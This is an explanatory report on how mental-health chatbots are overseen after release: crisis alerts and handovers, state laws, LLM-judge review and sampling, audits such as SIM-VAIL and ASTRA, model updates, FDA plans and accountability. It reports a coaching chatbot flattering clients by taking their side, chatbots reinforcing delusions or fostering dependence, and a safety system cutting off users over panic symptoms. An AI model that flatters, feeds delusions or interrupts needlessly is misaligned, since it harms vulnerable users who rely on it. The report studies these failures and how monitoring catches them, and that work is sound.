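Some companies have clinicians respond to the safety model's alerts. When Tee, the chatbot of the online-therapy company Talkspace, flags a risk, a live clinician decides what to do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Limbic's Unpacked also passes the patient to a human. How well either system protects a patient at 2 a.m. depends on how many people are on duty and how many alerts they are already handling.

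Employing clinicians doesn't guarantee a quick response. Modern Health, which offers therapy through its own provider network, tells clinicians to contact a client within 72 hours of an alert suggesting immediate safety concerns. These alerts come from questionnaires and a crisis-resource link, not from an AI conversation, but 72 hours is a long time to wait when a concern is described as immediate. Kaiser Permanente's *Emergency mental health practitioner accessibility* requires clinicians to see patients within six hours for emergency care and within 48 hours for urgent care. If the 2 a.m. client needed emergency care, a therapist who first saw the alert at nine would already have missed the six-hour limit.

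Under Rula's *Risk Assessment and Safety Planning Policy*, if a patient contacts the therapy company in a life-threatening crisis, staff encourage the patient to call 911, transfer the patient to a 24-hour crisis line, or do both. A transfer doesn't require a Rula clinician to be on duty at night, and it is easier for the patient than calling a number shown on a screen. A chatbot could similarly include a button that immediately opens a call or text conversation with 988, though the patient would still have to press it.

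Any of these arrangements needs a backup for when the first person doesn't respond. HPSO, which provides malpractice insurance, advises counsellors to have a system for delegating crises, because they can't always be available even during business hours. A portal could do this automatically. If the treating clinician hadn't opened an alert within 15 minutes, the software would pass it to a colleague on call, and then to a supervisor.

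### ChatGPT and Meta AI

People who use a general-purpose chatbot usually have no treating clinician whom the company could alert. OpenAI's alternative for adults is a friend or relative. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May 2026, that works as follows:

1. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If automated monitoring finds talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
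3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. OpenAI aims to complete this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app. It explains that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, but includes no part of the conversation.

Suppose the client in the earlier example had written to ChatGPT instead and had named her sister as her contact. The reviewers finish by three, and the sister reads the alert when she wakes at seven. OpenAI has met its target, but five hours have passed since the client wrote. The sister also knows less than the therapist would, because she can't see what the client wrote, but she may live nearby and have a key to the client's home.

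OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* includes a sample message that tells the contact, here the sister, "You're not responsible for keeping them safe". The help page describes the feature as neither an emergency service nor a crisis response system. It also states that a conversation won't be sent for human review if the user doesn't receive the warning in step 2, so this safeguard does nothing for an adult who hasn't named a contact.

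That may be most adults. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. OpenAI told NPR that the feature, Trusted Contact, had "good adoption" but gave no numbers. When an NPR producer set up a new account, the app never mentioned the feature, and when she asked about it, the chatbot at first suggested she was thinking of another app. The feature also didn't work in voice conversations.

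Suicide-prevention specialists gave NPR mixed opinions. Ursula Whiteside, whose organisation runs peer-support groups, said people who had had suicidal thoughts told her they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide-prevention clinic in Alabama, doubted that a chatbot could persuade someone who had never confided in anyone, since people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden. Both points favour offering the feature to everyone at sign-up. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins also recommends this.

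OpenAI can alert parents about their teenagers after human review. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes similar alerts from Meta AI for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. Meta is also building a way to contact the emergency services if an adult or a teenager seems to be at imminent risk of suicide.

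The table shows who would learn of a recognised danger at 2 a.m.

| Service | First person alerted | Published time limit | Likely position at 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow Therapy's coach | Treating clinician | None on its help page | Alert waits for the next login |
| Ash | Nobody, unless the user makes contact | None | User sees a banner with crisis resources |
| ChatGPT with Trusted Contact | OpenAI reviewer, then the contact | Aim of under an hour for the review | Contact may be asleep |
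| ChatGPT without Trusted Contact (adults) | Nobody, unless the user makes contact | None | User may see a helpline number |

### What state laws require

Two US states require crisis protocols for companion chatbots, which are systems that keep up a human-like relationship with a user. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service such as 988. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires operators to have and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis line. From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many of these referrals they made.

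As passed, neither law requires anyone to contact the user, so an operator can comply by reliably showing a phone number. California's annual reports will count referrals but not the people who got help, so they will have the same limitation as the published tests. It is also uncertain whether either law covers a purpose-built coach that avoids acting as a companion.

The Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board tells therapists to understand the emergency-response limits of the AI tools they use with patients and to set up appropriate protocols. For Grow's clients, that should include the therapist and client agreeing, before the first use, on what the client will do if the coach shuts off at night.

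### Contacting others without consent

If a person in danger doesn't call anyone, the operator or clinician may have to decide whether to contact a relative or the emergency services against that person's wishes. Crisis workers sometimes call such an intervention "unconsented rescue".

The case for intervening rests on deaths that somebody might have prevented. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide, had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. In a case like hers, respecting the user's silence means nobody who could help finds out. A suicidal crisis often passes, and many people who survive one are later glad that someone stepped in.

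The law already limits therapists' confidentiality. In *Tarasoff* (1976), the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must take reasonable steps to protect that person. States have since adopted different versions of this duty, and some permit a warning without requiring one. When the patient is the one in danger, US health-privacy rules allow a clinician to disclose information to prevent a serious and imminent threat. Who is liable when a clinician sees an alert too late is a separate question.

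OpenAI treats threats to others differently from self-harm. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says it notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It later made an exception for minors. Dexerto's *ChatGPT will now contact police if it detects “imminent harm” from user* quotes the company's plan to try the parents first and then contact the authorities if harm is imminent.

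Many alerts are false, and most true ones concern suicidal thoughts rather than an attempt in progress, so automatically contacting the emergency services would send police to many people who don't need them. These visits can be frightening and sometimes turn violent. People who are visited by police after confiding in a chatbot may never confide in a chatbot or a therapist again. Grow asks its therapists to consider what sending law enforcement to a client's home may mean in some communities, and to reserve welfare checks for imminent danger.

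Calling relatives can be the wrong response to an alert. If the emergency contact is a violent partner, notifying them could put the client at greater risk.

Responders also need to know where the person is. Critics quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI signals possible policy shift on suicide among younger users* asked how accurately OpenAI could identify and locate a person at risk. An IP address often gives only an approximate area, and a billing address may be out of date. Meta made over 19,000 referrals to emergency services in a year because of posts on Facebook and Instagram, but that number doesn't show how many of those people responders found or how many were in danger.

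Crisis lines have faced this choice for much longer. Under the *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2023), a counsellor should ideally get a supervisor's approval before asking for emergency dispatch. A supervisor must review every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours, whether or not the caller agreed to it. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (Gould et al., 2016) examined reports of 491 calls from people whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk. Counsellors got the caller to collaborate on staying safe in about three-quarters of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration in about a quarter. The study recorded what counsellors did, so it can't show whether those dispatches saved lives or drove people away from crisis lines.

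It does suggest that most people at imminent risk will cooperate when a trained person talks to them. Neither a safety model nor a reviewer who only reads a transcript can have that conversation, so an operator should get a person to call or message the user before anyone involves the police. If the user has described a definite plan and can't be reached, a clinician who knows her and where she is has good reason to send help without consent, much more than a company that has only a classifier's score and an approximate location.

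Asking for key details in advance makes many of these decisions easier. The Behavioral Health Institute's *Crisis Management and Risk Assessment* (2024), a training course for telehealth clinicians, recommends starting every appointment by confirming the patient's location, the best phone number, an emergency contact and permission to call that contact. The course notes that people panic in emergencies and may be unable to explain where they are. A chatbot service could collect the same details at sign-up and confirm the location when a conversation first becomes worrying, while the person is still answering.

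### When a handover feels like rejection

Even a correct escalation can hurt the person it is meant to protect. If the conversation stops and a phone number appears just after someone has written down a suicidal thought for the first time, they may conclude that they said something wrong or that they are too much trouble. They may also leave such thoughts out next time, which would make the next crisis harder to detect.

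Balcombe and colleagues connect this reaction to many people's reason for using chatbots, which is that they experience them as an "emotional sanctuary". They propose "trauma-informed escalation", which keeps some continuity while moving the person towards human care. The scoring framework in Sentio's study also supports continuity, since one of its five behaviours is an invitation to continue the conversation, an item that Grow's pause would fail.

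Grow's pause is reasonable because a language model that keeps talking to someone in acute danger may make things worse. However, the client can open ChatGPT on the same phone. Scult and colleagues acknowledge this but report that, in their experience, clients generally see the benefit of a supervised tool. They give no figures, and a client who has just lost access to that tool in the middle of the night is probably the least likely to wait for it.

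After an alert, a service could replace the open-ended conversation with a short, fixed sequence of messages written by clinicians. The messages would thank the person for speaking up, explain why the coach is stopping and when her therapist will see the alert, and stay on the screen while she connects to a crisis line. Because no model would compose the messages, the service could test every one beforehand. Talkspace's *Responding to a Clinical Crisis* similarly advises the company's clinicians to begin by acknowledging the client's experience and to pace the conversation to the client.

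Follow-up the next day also matters. According to 988 Lifeline (2023) guidance, people tend to be more motivated and face fewer barriers to getting care when a crisis centre follows up before their next appointment. For a client of Grow, the therapist should make the follow-up call before anyone turns the coach back on. Otherwise, the client's first contact after the crisis could be the coach's automated greeting, which a language model writes from her earlier conversations, such as Smalley's example, "How did that stressful meeting go?"

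## Reviewing a service after release

An operator that reads only its alerts will learn little about the conversations its safety model missed, or poor advice that was not dangerous enough to trigger one. To find those, someone has to review conversations after they end. Grow Therapy has published an unusually detailed account of its review process. Its reviewers read only some of the coaching tool's roughly 350,000 conversations over ten months.

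### How Grow Therapy chooses what to read

The company's review is a form of human-on-the-loop oversight. Scult and colleagues describe a cycle that works roughly like this:

1. An LLM judge scores every conversation on qualities such as empathy, safety, clinical appropriateness and effectiveness.
2. Licensed psychologists and clinical social workers read a subset. Conversations with a safety event come first, and the reviewers sample low-scoring and unusually long ones at higher rates than the rest.
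3. They also read a random sample of conversations that nothing has flagged.
4. Clinicians and engineers discuss the findings and change the coach's prompt, the safety thresholds or the judge itself.
5. A new prompt has to pass tests with simulated clients. Grow then compares it with the current prompt in live use, looking at quality scores, safety and measures such as clients' progress towards their goals.

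In one of the company's mock conversations, a client complains that a friend uses bipolar disorder as an excuse to be mean. The coach agrees, calls the situation unhealthy and encourages the client to pull away from the friend. The judge rates the coach's empathy as good but its effectiveness, resistance to flattery and respect for boundaries as unacceptable. It still rates the conversation's overall quality as acceptable, so an operator that ranked conversations by the overall rating alone might never send this one to a clinician.

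### Two corrections

Grow's reviewers found that the safety system was sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, possibly because people having a panic attack often say they feel as if they are dying. The reviewers judged these interruptions disproportionate, and Grow recalibrated the thresholds. Scult and colleagues report that false alarms fell and that the system still detected genuine concerns, but they give no figures for either. The claim about detection needs more evidence than the one about false alarms, because an operator can readily count false alarms but may have to wait a long time for enough real emergencies to show that it isn't missing more of them. Panic-like symptoms such as a racing heart and chest pain can also be signs of a medical emergency, which the same safety model is supposed to catch.

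The other correction concerned flattery. Reviewers noticed that when clients described conflicts with other people, the coach tended to take the client's side instead of helping them think about their own part in it. The team found that long conversation memory contributed to this. A language model has no memory between messages, so the software sends it earlier parts of the conversation each time. If a client has called her husband selfish in thirty messages, the model receives all thirty and tends to reply in line with them. Grow shortened the history the coach receives, and the coach's scores for resisting flattery improved.

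This is the more impressive of the two findings. Reviewers could find the panic problem by reading alerts, but a coach that agrees with its clients triggers no alerts and probably gets few complaints. Shortening the coach's memory to fix this, however, may also make it lose important information, such as a client's remark two weeks ago that she had stopped taking her medication. An operator can reduce this risk by giving the safety model more history than the coach, since the safety model doesn't have to write an agreeable reply.

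### What the fourfold figure means

The main evidence that the judge helps is that clinicians found the conversations it had flagged to be poor about four times as often as unflagged ones. A reviewer with limited time can therefore find more poor conversations by reading flagged ones than by picking at random.

Scult and colleagues also write that the flagged conversations captured "a substantial proportion of quality concerns". That depends on how many conversations the judge flags, which they don't report. If *f* is the share it flags, and a flagged conversation is four times as likely to be poor as an unflagged one, then the share of all poor conversations that it catches is:

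4*f* ÷ (1 + 3*f*)

| Share of conversations flagged | Share of poor conversations caught |
|---|---|
| 2% | 8% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |

A judge that flagged one conversation in twenty would therefore miss about five-sixths of the poor ones. It would have to flag a fifth of all conversations, or about 70,000 over the ten months, to catch half the poor ones. The fourfold figure may also be too high if reviewers could see the judge's scores before forming their own opinion, and the paper doesn't mention whether Grow hid them.

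When the judge gave a conversation a low score and the safety system had also stepped in, clinicians were less likely to find a problem. Scult and colleagues think the safety system had often already steered the conversation in a better direction. Alternatively, the judge may give these conversations low scores simply because they stop abruptly.

The paper has no comparison group and does not report a miss rate, how many conversations clinicians read, or any measure of whether clients got better. The closest substitutes are two results from the automated scoring: clients' language became more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations, and 64.9% ended with the client more motivated or readier to act. A coach that flattered its clients could do well on both, and some people would feel better after writing about their day to anyone. All five authors also have ties to Grow. These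 limits do not make the two corrections less believable. The corrections show that the process can find faults, but they do not show how many remain.

### Why the random sample matters most

Clinicians can estimate how many faults remain only by reading the random sample. Reading flagged conversations tells them how often the judge is wrong when it flags one, but nothing about the conversations it wrongly passed. If the judge's scores alone determined which conversations people read, those mistakes could go on indefinitely.

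Reviewers need a large sample to find rare failures. Suppose the coach makes a serious mistake in one conversation in 1,000, or about 350 times in Grow's ten months. The chance that *n* randomly chosen conversations include at least one of these mistakes is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That chance is 26% with 300 reviews and about 50% with 700. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 reviews, which follows from the rule of three.

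At five minutes each, 3,000 reviews would take 250 hours, or 25 hours a month. A company of Grow's size can afford that, but three things make the real requirement higher:

- Reviewers also miss things. If they recognised the mistake only two times in three, they would need about 4,500 reviews.
- Finding one case doesn't establish how common the mistake is. An operator that wanted to see about ten cases, enough for a rough estimate, would have to read 10,000 conversations.
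- The system keeps changing. If Grow introduced a new prompt every month and read 300 random conversations on each, it would have only a 26% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 mistake before the next prompt replaced it.

Operators can make better use of their reviewers' time by sampling some groups more heavily, such as new users or people who write at night, and then weighting the results so that those groups don't distort the overall results. They should still keep part of the sample random, because the choice of groups to oversample is a guess about where the failures are.

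Better automated monitoring would also help. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of ASTRA, a monitor that is separate from the chatbot and assesses whole conversations. Licensed clinicians wrote 100 synthetic conversations for the test, some with subtle signs of risk and some with none. ASTRA caught every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm, but missed about a quarter of the cases in which the AI therapist responded badly to those signs. It also missed about a third of the therapist's rude or otherwise inappropriate remarks.

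The numbers are small, but ASTRA was weaker at finding faults in the chatbot's replies, which is mainly what reviewers depend on the judge to do after release. The live safety model already looks for danger in what users write.

### SIM-VAIL and gradual escalation

Random sampling finds bad conversations, but some harm builds up through replies that each look supportive. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) call this a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. For example, warm agreement helps many people but can strengthen the beliefs of someone who is starting to see hidden threats everywhere. Their auditing method, SIM-VAIL, simulates such loops.

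A language model played a user with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, finding reassurance or becoming close to the chatbot. The simulated user tried to draw out an unsafe reply without openly asking for anything forbidden, and the conversation stopped when the user succeeded or after ten turns. Each of the 30 profiles talked to nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations. An LLM judge scored the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

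Among the simulated conditions, concerning behaviour was highest with psychosis and mania and lowest with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It was much less common with simulated users who had no vulnerability. On a scale where lower is better, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, close to the best possible score. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Because Claude models had played the users and judged the replies, the team retested Sonnet with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet's score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok. The companies have since released newer models than those tested.

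Risk rose as conversations went on, fastest with mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe, some worsened gradually, some went wrong almost at once, and some recovered. Part of the average rise comes from the study design, because the simulated user kept pushing until it got an unsafe reply, then stopped. A second experiment is therefore more informative. The team replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each of 482 conversations with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower for risk than in the original version. The effect was small but lasted for all five turns, so catching the first bad reply seems to make later replies safer too.

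Twenty-seven clinicians rated a sample of exchanges. They agreed moderately with the judge (a correlation of 0.49), and slightly more than they agreed with one another (0.41). This supports using the judge but also shows how much clinicians differ over what counts as concerning when nobody has said anything plainly dangerous.

SIM-VAIL does not measure long-term harm, although it is sometimes cited as a way to detect it. Its conversations last at most ten turns and have no second session, so it shows how a chatbot can drift within one session but not how a person comes to depend on it over months. It also tested the models directly, without the prompts, filters and memory that a service adds. An operator can address this second limitation by running the 30 profiles against its finished product.

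### Tracking people across sessions

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) discusses a 28-day OpenAI study in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day about personal, open-ended or non-personal topics. At the start, participants preferred people to AI for emotional support. After a month their preference had shifted meaningfully towards AI, although the study hadn't prompted the chatbot to offer such support. This change isn't necessarily harmful, but a reviewer who read only one of the conversations would have had no reason to flag that conversation.

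A single message can sometimes reveal dependence. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relational risks with AI companions, one participant told the chatbot how sad it was to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". More often, the study found dependence in a habit of turning to the companion more and more for reassurance and help with personal difficulties. Software has to compare conversations over time to detect such a habit.

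Williams and colleagues want oversight to follow users across sessions, but note that services still rarely monitor psychological outcomes systematically after release, beyond detecting acute risk. The FDA's advisory committee also asked for monitoring of engagement patterns and possible overuse.

Balcombe and colleagues propose four signs to watch for: growing dependency, loss of reflective distance, resistance to the chatbot's limits and delay in moving to human care. They present these as hypotheses. Before anyone relies on them, researchers would have to define each one precisely, check that independent coders agree and compare the results with established questionnaires.

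Some of the signs would be fairly easy to measure. Suppose a client uses a coach three times a week in March and twenty times a week in May, mostly after midnight. She repeatedly asks whether a colleague is angry with her, and the coach reassures her each time. She has stopped mentioning her sister and has cancelled two therapy appointments. An LLM judge might rate every conversation as good, but software that compared May with March could count night-time sessions, repeated requests for reassurance and cancelled appointments, which together suggest both dependence and avoidance.

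They don't prove either. She may have a newborn baby, or her sister may have died, in which case the coach could be helping her through a terrible month. Balcombe and colleagues therefore want such patterns to prompt a clinician to ask about the client's use of AI, with a supported move to human care where necessary. A short summary before the next appointment would probably work better than another alert. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the FDA's committee that frequent dashboard alerts are often ignored.

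All of this requires close surveillance. The operator has to link months of intimate conversations to one person and draw conclusions about them that they haven't stated and might not accept. A service that deletes transcripts after 30 days protects the person's privacy but also erases the evidence of patterns that develop over a longer period. Grow limits access to designated quality reviewers and the client's own clinician, which helps, but a longer record would still do more damage if it leaked.

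To collect less data, operators could calculate a few weekly counts, keep those and delete the text. They could also ask the client once a month how she is sleeping, whom she has talked to and whether she has put off seeing anyone because she had the coach. She might not answer honestly, but she would know what the operator was trying to find out.

The case for tracking is strongest when somebody can act on the result. A treating clinician can raise the subject gently with a patient she knows. A general-purpose chatbot company that built the same profiles would usually have no clinician to give them to. It would be collecting sensitive inferences about millions of people and could do little with them except change how the chatbot behaves. For users of these chatbots, *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* suggests a lighter measure, a brief notice when a conversation has turned into emotional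 support. It also recommends that regulators separate such conversations from engagement targets.

### When the supplier changes the model

People who depend on a chatbot notice when it changes. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* missed the poems and affectionate messages a companion used to send and complained to it that "you don't do those things anymore". For a clinical service, the more serious danger is that a change makes the chatbot less safe without anyone noticing. That change may come from the supplier updating the foundation model rather than from the operator.

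To investigate such a change, an operator needs to record the model version, system prompt, memory setting, safety threshold and judge version for each conversation. Suppose safety scores fall in June. If the operator replaced its judge in the same week as the supplier updated the model, it may be unable to tell whether the coach became worse or the marking became stricter. Even a change to the judge's prompt may affect the marking. After the ASTRA team added potential harm to minors to its judge's prompt, the judge caught 55% of inappropriate therapist remarks, compared with 79% before. The two prompts ran on different conversations with few such remarks in each, so the difference could be chance, but an operator that saw the same drop would have to find out whether it was.

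Operators also need to learn of model updates in time to respond. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate with the supplier for advance notice and "version pinning", which means continuing to use a fixed version until they choose to move. Pinning only delays the change, since suppliers eventually retire old versions. In 2024 Innolitics also asked the FDA whether rerunning a test every night would be enough to detect unannounced changes to a supplier's model. Innolitics sells this kind of work, but a nightly test is an inexpensive precaution for any operator.

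Covington reports that the FDA is asking for comments on such contracts and technical controls. The agency has also suggested a voluntary master file. A supplier would use it to give the FDA confidential information about a model, and device manufacturers could then refer to the file. It could include commitments to announce updates. The FDA recognises that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose", and a small mental-health company has little power to make them do so.

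The operator should put each new version through the tests that the old one passed before release. It can then run the new version on real messages while clients still receive the old version's replies, and have clinicians compare the two sets of replies. If the results are good, it can move a small share of clients to the new version first and, for a few weeks, read more randomly selected conversations than usual.

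### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA has a formal procedure for changes to authorised medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each. The agency's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), applies to AI-enabled devices in general.

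A plan of this kind could easily cover Grow's panic correction if Grow's coach were an authorised device. It could state that the threshold may move within a certain range, as long as the system still detects a set share of test emergencies. A new foundation model is much harder to describe in advance, because it could change every reply in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the supplier can list. Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025) describes unresolved questions for mental-health devices, including how specific a plan can be, how far automatic updates may go and how users should learn of them.

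There is little practical experience to draw on. Worst Pills, Best Pills (2026), a publication on drug safety, reported that the FDA had not approved any AI psychotherapy chatbot as of early February 2026. Companies don't need a plan for products sold as wellness tools and can change them whenever they like.

The FDA is also considering a larger trade, in which it would accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. That monitoring could include repeated benchmarks, clinicians' review of sampled outputs and checks for drift. Innolitics strongly supports this because a study before release tests one frozen version, while monitoring follows the product as people use it. Lenz doubts the agency will follow through, because it has offered similar trades before and been reluctant to make them.

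Innolitics is right that studies of a frozen version go out of date. But monitoring finds a harm only after patients have suffered it, and the rarer the harm, the more patients must use the service before monitoring detects it. Reading 300 random conversations a month is a poor way to discover a fault that a trial could have found. Relying more on monitoring and less on trials seems reasonable for a coach that offers breathing exercises, but much less so for a chatbot that treats severe depression by itself.

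People who spoke to the FDA's committee disagreed about who should do the retesting. Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team thought developers should test continuously while the FDA audits their process. Miguel Amador of Complear Health wanted independent bodies involved as well. Researchers from MIT proposed a practical way to allow that by requiring companies to open a testing interface, so that outsiders can run simulated crises on the current version. Diana Zuckerman thought evaluating a constantly changing system was nearly impossible, especially for an understaffed agency. Her objection is a good argument for the MIT proposal, since outside testers would take on some of the work.

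### Who collects reports of harm

Internal review covers one company's product. Finding a fault that several services share, perhaps because they use the same foundation model, requires a place where people can report harm. The existing systems cover only part of the field:

| System | Who reports | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FDA adverse-event system | Manufacturers must report; patients and clinicians may | Products the FDA regulates, including medical devices |
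| MHRA reporting for manufacturers (Great Britain) | Manufacturers must report serious incidents | Software that counts as a medical device |
| MHRA Yellow Card scheme | Public and professionals may report | Regulated digital mental-health tools |
| OECD incident monitor | The monitor draws on published articles | AI incidents of all kinds |

The FDA launched its new system in March 2026 to combine several databases and planned to move device reports into it in May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the launch doesn't change what device companies have to report. Companies therefore still don't have to report to it about a wellness app or general-purpose chatbot that isn't a medical device.

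Stricter rules on monitoring devices after release came into force in Britain in June 2025, and Britain has gone further in explaining which risks manufacturers should recognise. In its *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025), the UK medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) gives therapy chatbots that enable suicidal thoughts or delusions as an example. But the same gap remains, because the MHRA acknowledges that some products are classed as wellbeing or lifestyle tools. The counsellors' association BACP is concerned, in its *New guidance on safe use of mental health apps*, that many people are turning to these tools.

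Press reports partly fill the gap. The OECD's *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Linked to Harm and Lawsuits* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists worsening mental health, encouragement of self-harm and wrongful-death suits. Its summary is AI-generated. A collection of press reports can show that a type of harm occurs but not how often, because journalists mostly cover deaths and lawsuits.

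Several groups have proposed better ways to track problems after release. The American Medical Association asked Congress in April 2026 to require continuous safety monitoring and adverse-event reporting, according to HIT Consultant (2026). *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* proposes a public register, like those for drugs, where clinicians, users and relatives could all submit reports. In 2024, FDA advisers suggested a central database of errors, as RAPS reported at the time.

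A register would work only if people recognised the harm, which is doubtful. Even researchers often leave harm out of their papers. In a review cited by the MHRA, only 26% of trials of digital mental-health tools reported adverse events in their main publication. A clinician can't report a chatbot that the patient has never mentioned, and someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may regard it as the best thing in her life. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad's *Digital mental health technology user and public perspectives*, commissioned by the MHRA, examines whether people notice such harm and whether a reporting button inside apps would encourage them to report it.

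A report button in the software could at least attach the model version and, with the user's permission, the conversation. A relative filling in a form months later is unlikely to have either. The form would also need to allow for harm that develops slowly. Drug and device reports usually describe an event on a particular date, but a family may only be able to say that a daughter used a chatbot every night from January to June and gradually stopped seeing her friends.

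## Who is accountable when oversight fails

When a patient comes to harm, the family, the regulator and the operator may all ask who was accountable and mean different things. The word covers at least four:

- Answering for a decision means explaining it, such as why the operator set its alert threshold at a particular level.
- Legal liability means paying compensation or a penalty.
- Professional discipline means that a licensing board can reprimand a clinician or take away the right to practise.
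- The duty to repair and report means finding the fault, fixing it, and telling the patient and any regulator that needs to know.

Each form of accountability can happen without the others. A company can settle a lawsuit without explaining its decisions or changing its software, and a board can suspend a therapist while the product that failed stays on sale.

### A message that nobody noticed

Suppose a man with depression sees a therapist every Friday. Between sessions he uses a coaching chatbot that she recommended. One company operates the chatbot, and another supplies its foundation model. At 11 p.m. on a Tuesday, he writes that he has given his dog to his brother and paid off his debts, and that he feels calmer than he has in months.

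A clinician might recognise the message as possible preparation for suicide. The safety model gives it a low risk score, the chatbot congratulates the man on getting organised, and his therapist receives no alert. A clinician employed by the operator reads a sample of conversations each week, but this one isn't in the sample. On Thursday the man attempts suicide and survives with a permanent injury.

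| | Controlled | Knew | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The model's training, general safeguards and updates | Results of its own tests, but nothing about this patient | A reasonably safe model for foreseeable uses; honest documentation; notice of known faults |
| Service operator | Choice of model, prompt, alert threshold, staffing and what clinicians can see | How often its detector misses hints, if it had measured this; the message was on its servers | A tested detector, a working route to a person, truthful marketing and an investigation |
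| Treating clinician | Her recommendation of the chatbot, the treatment plan and the appointments | His history, but not the message | Competent assessment of suicide risk, an explanation of the chatbot's limits, a crisis plan |
| Reviewing clinician | Her own ratings and reports, but not the threshold or the sample | Faults in the conversations she had read | Careful reading and prompt reports of any pattern |

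The operator is the most accountable because it chose the detector and decided that no person would review messages with low scores. It could also have foreseen the failure, since chatbots often responded poorly to indirect signs of suicide risk in the SAFE-Teen tests.

One missed message doesn't show that the supplier's model was defective, since every model makes some errors. The supplier would bear more of the responsibility if it had known that an update made the model worse at recognising hints and hadn't told its customers.

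On these facts, the therapist did little wrong if she had assessed his risk and told him that nobody reads the messages as they arrive. If an alert had sat unopened in her portal for two days, she would share the blame. So would the operator if it had set no deadline and arranged no backup.

The case is harder if the portal lets the therapist read every conversation and she never does. A court could ask whether a reasonable therapist would have looked, especially if the patient had attempted suicide before. But few therapists could read forty pages of chat a week for each patient, and most would be doing it unpaid. An operator that offers full access may therefore make the therapist responsible for conversations she doesn't have time to read.

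The reviewing clinician isn't to blame for a conversation the detector never sent her. If she had reported three similar misses the month before and the operator hadn't fixed the detector, the operator would be much more to blame, because it would have known about the fault.

To win compensation for negligence, the man would also have to prove that missing the message led to his injury. He would need to show that an alert would have reached somebody who would have acted before Thursday and probably prevented the attempt. An operator with a poor response system could argue that the alert would have gone unread anyway. This might weaken the claim about the detector, but the operator would in effect be admitting that its response system was inadequate, and the man's lawyers could sue over that instead.

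Licensing boards can discipline only the two clinicians. The operator is mainly responsible for the repair and should search for similar messages that scored low, correct the detector, and tell the man and his therapist what happened. Registered healthcare providers in England have a legal duty to tell patients about serious safety incidents, but a company that sells coaching may not be a registered provider.

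### Final responsibility and the moral crumple zone

The usual proposal is that clinicians keep final responsibility, however much of the work the software does. Roca and colleagues describe this as a consistent theme in analyses of European, British and American regulation. The reviews covered by Triantafyllidis and colleagues' meta-review all recommended continuous human oversight, and those on mental health stressed its importance in emergencies.

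The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents US medical licensing boards, advised in 2024 that physicians are ultimately responsible for their use of AI and should be able to explain why they followed an AI recommendation. The American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance on AI in practice also leaves final decisions to psychologists.

Holding the clinician accountable makes sense because a patient needs one identifiable person to turn to, and a clinician has training, a licence and a duty to that patient. Without this rule, a careless therapist could blame the software for a treatment plan she never read.

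The main objection to the rule is that it can place blame on people who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person closest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company that built it.

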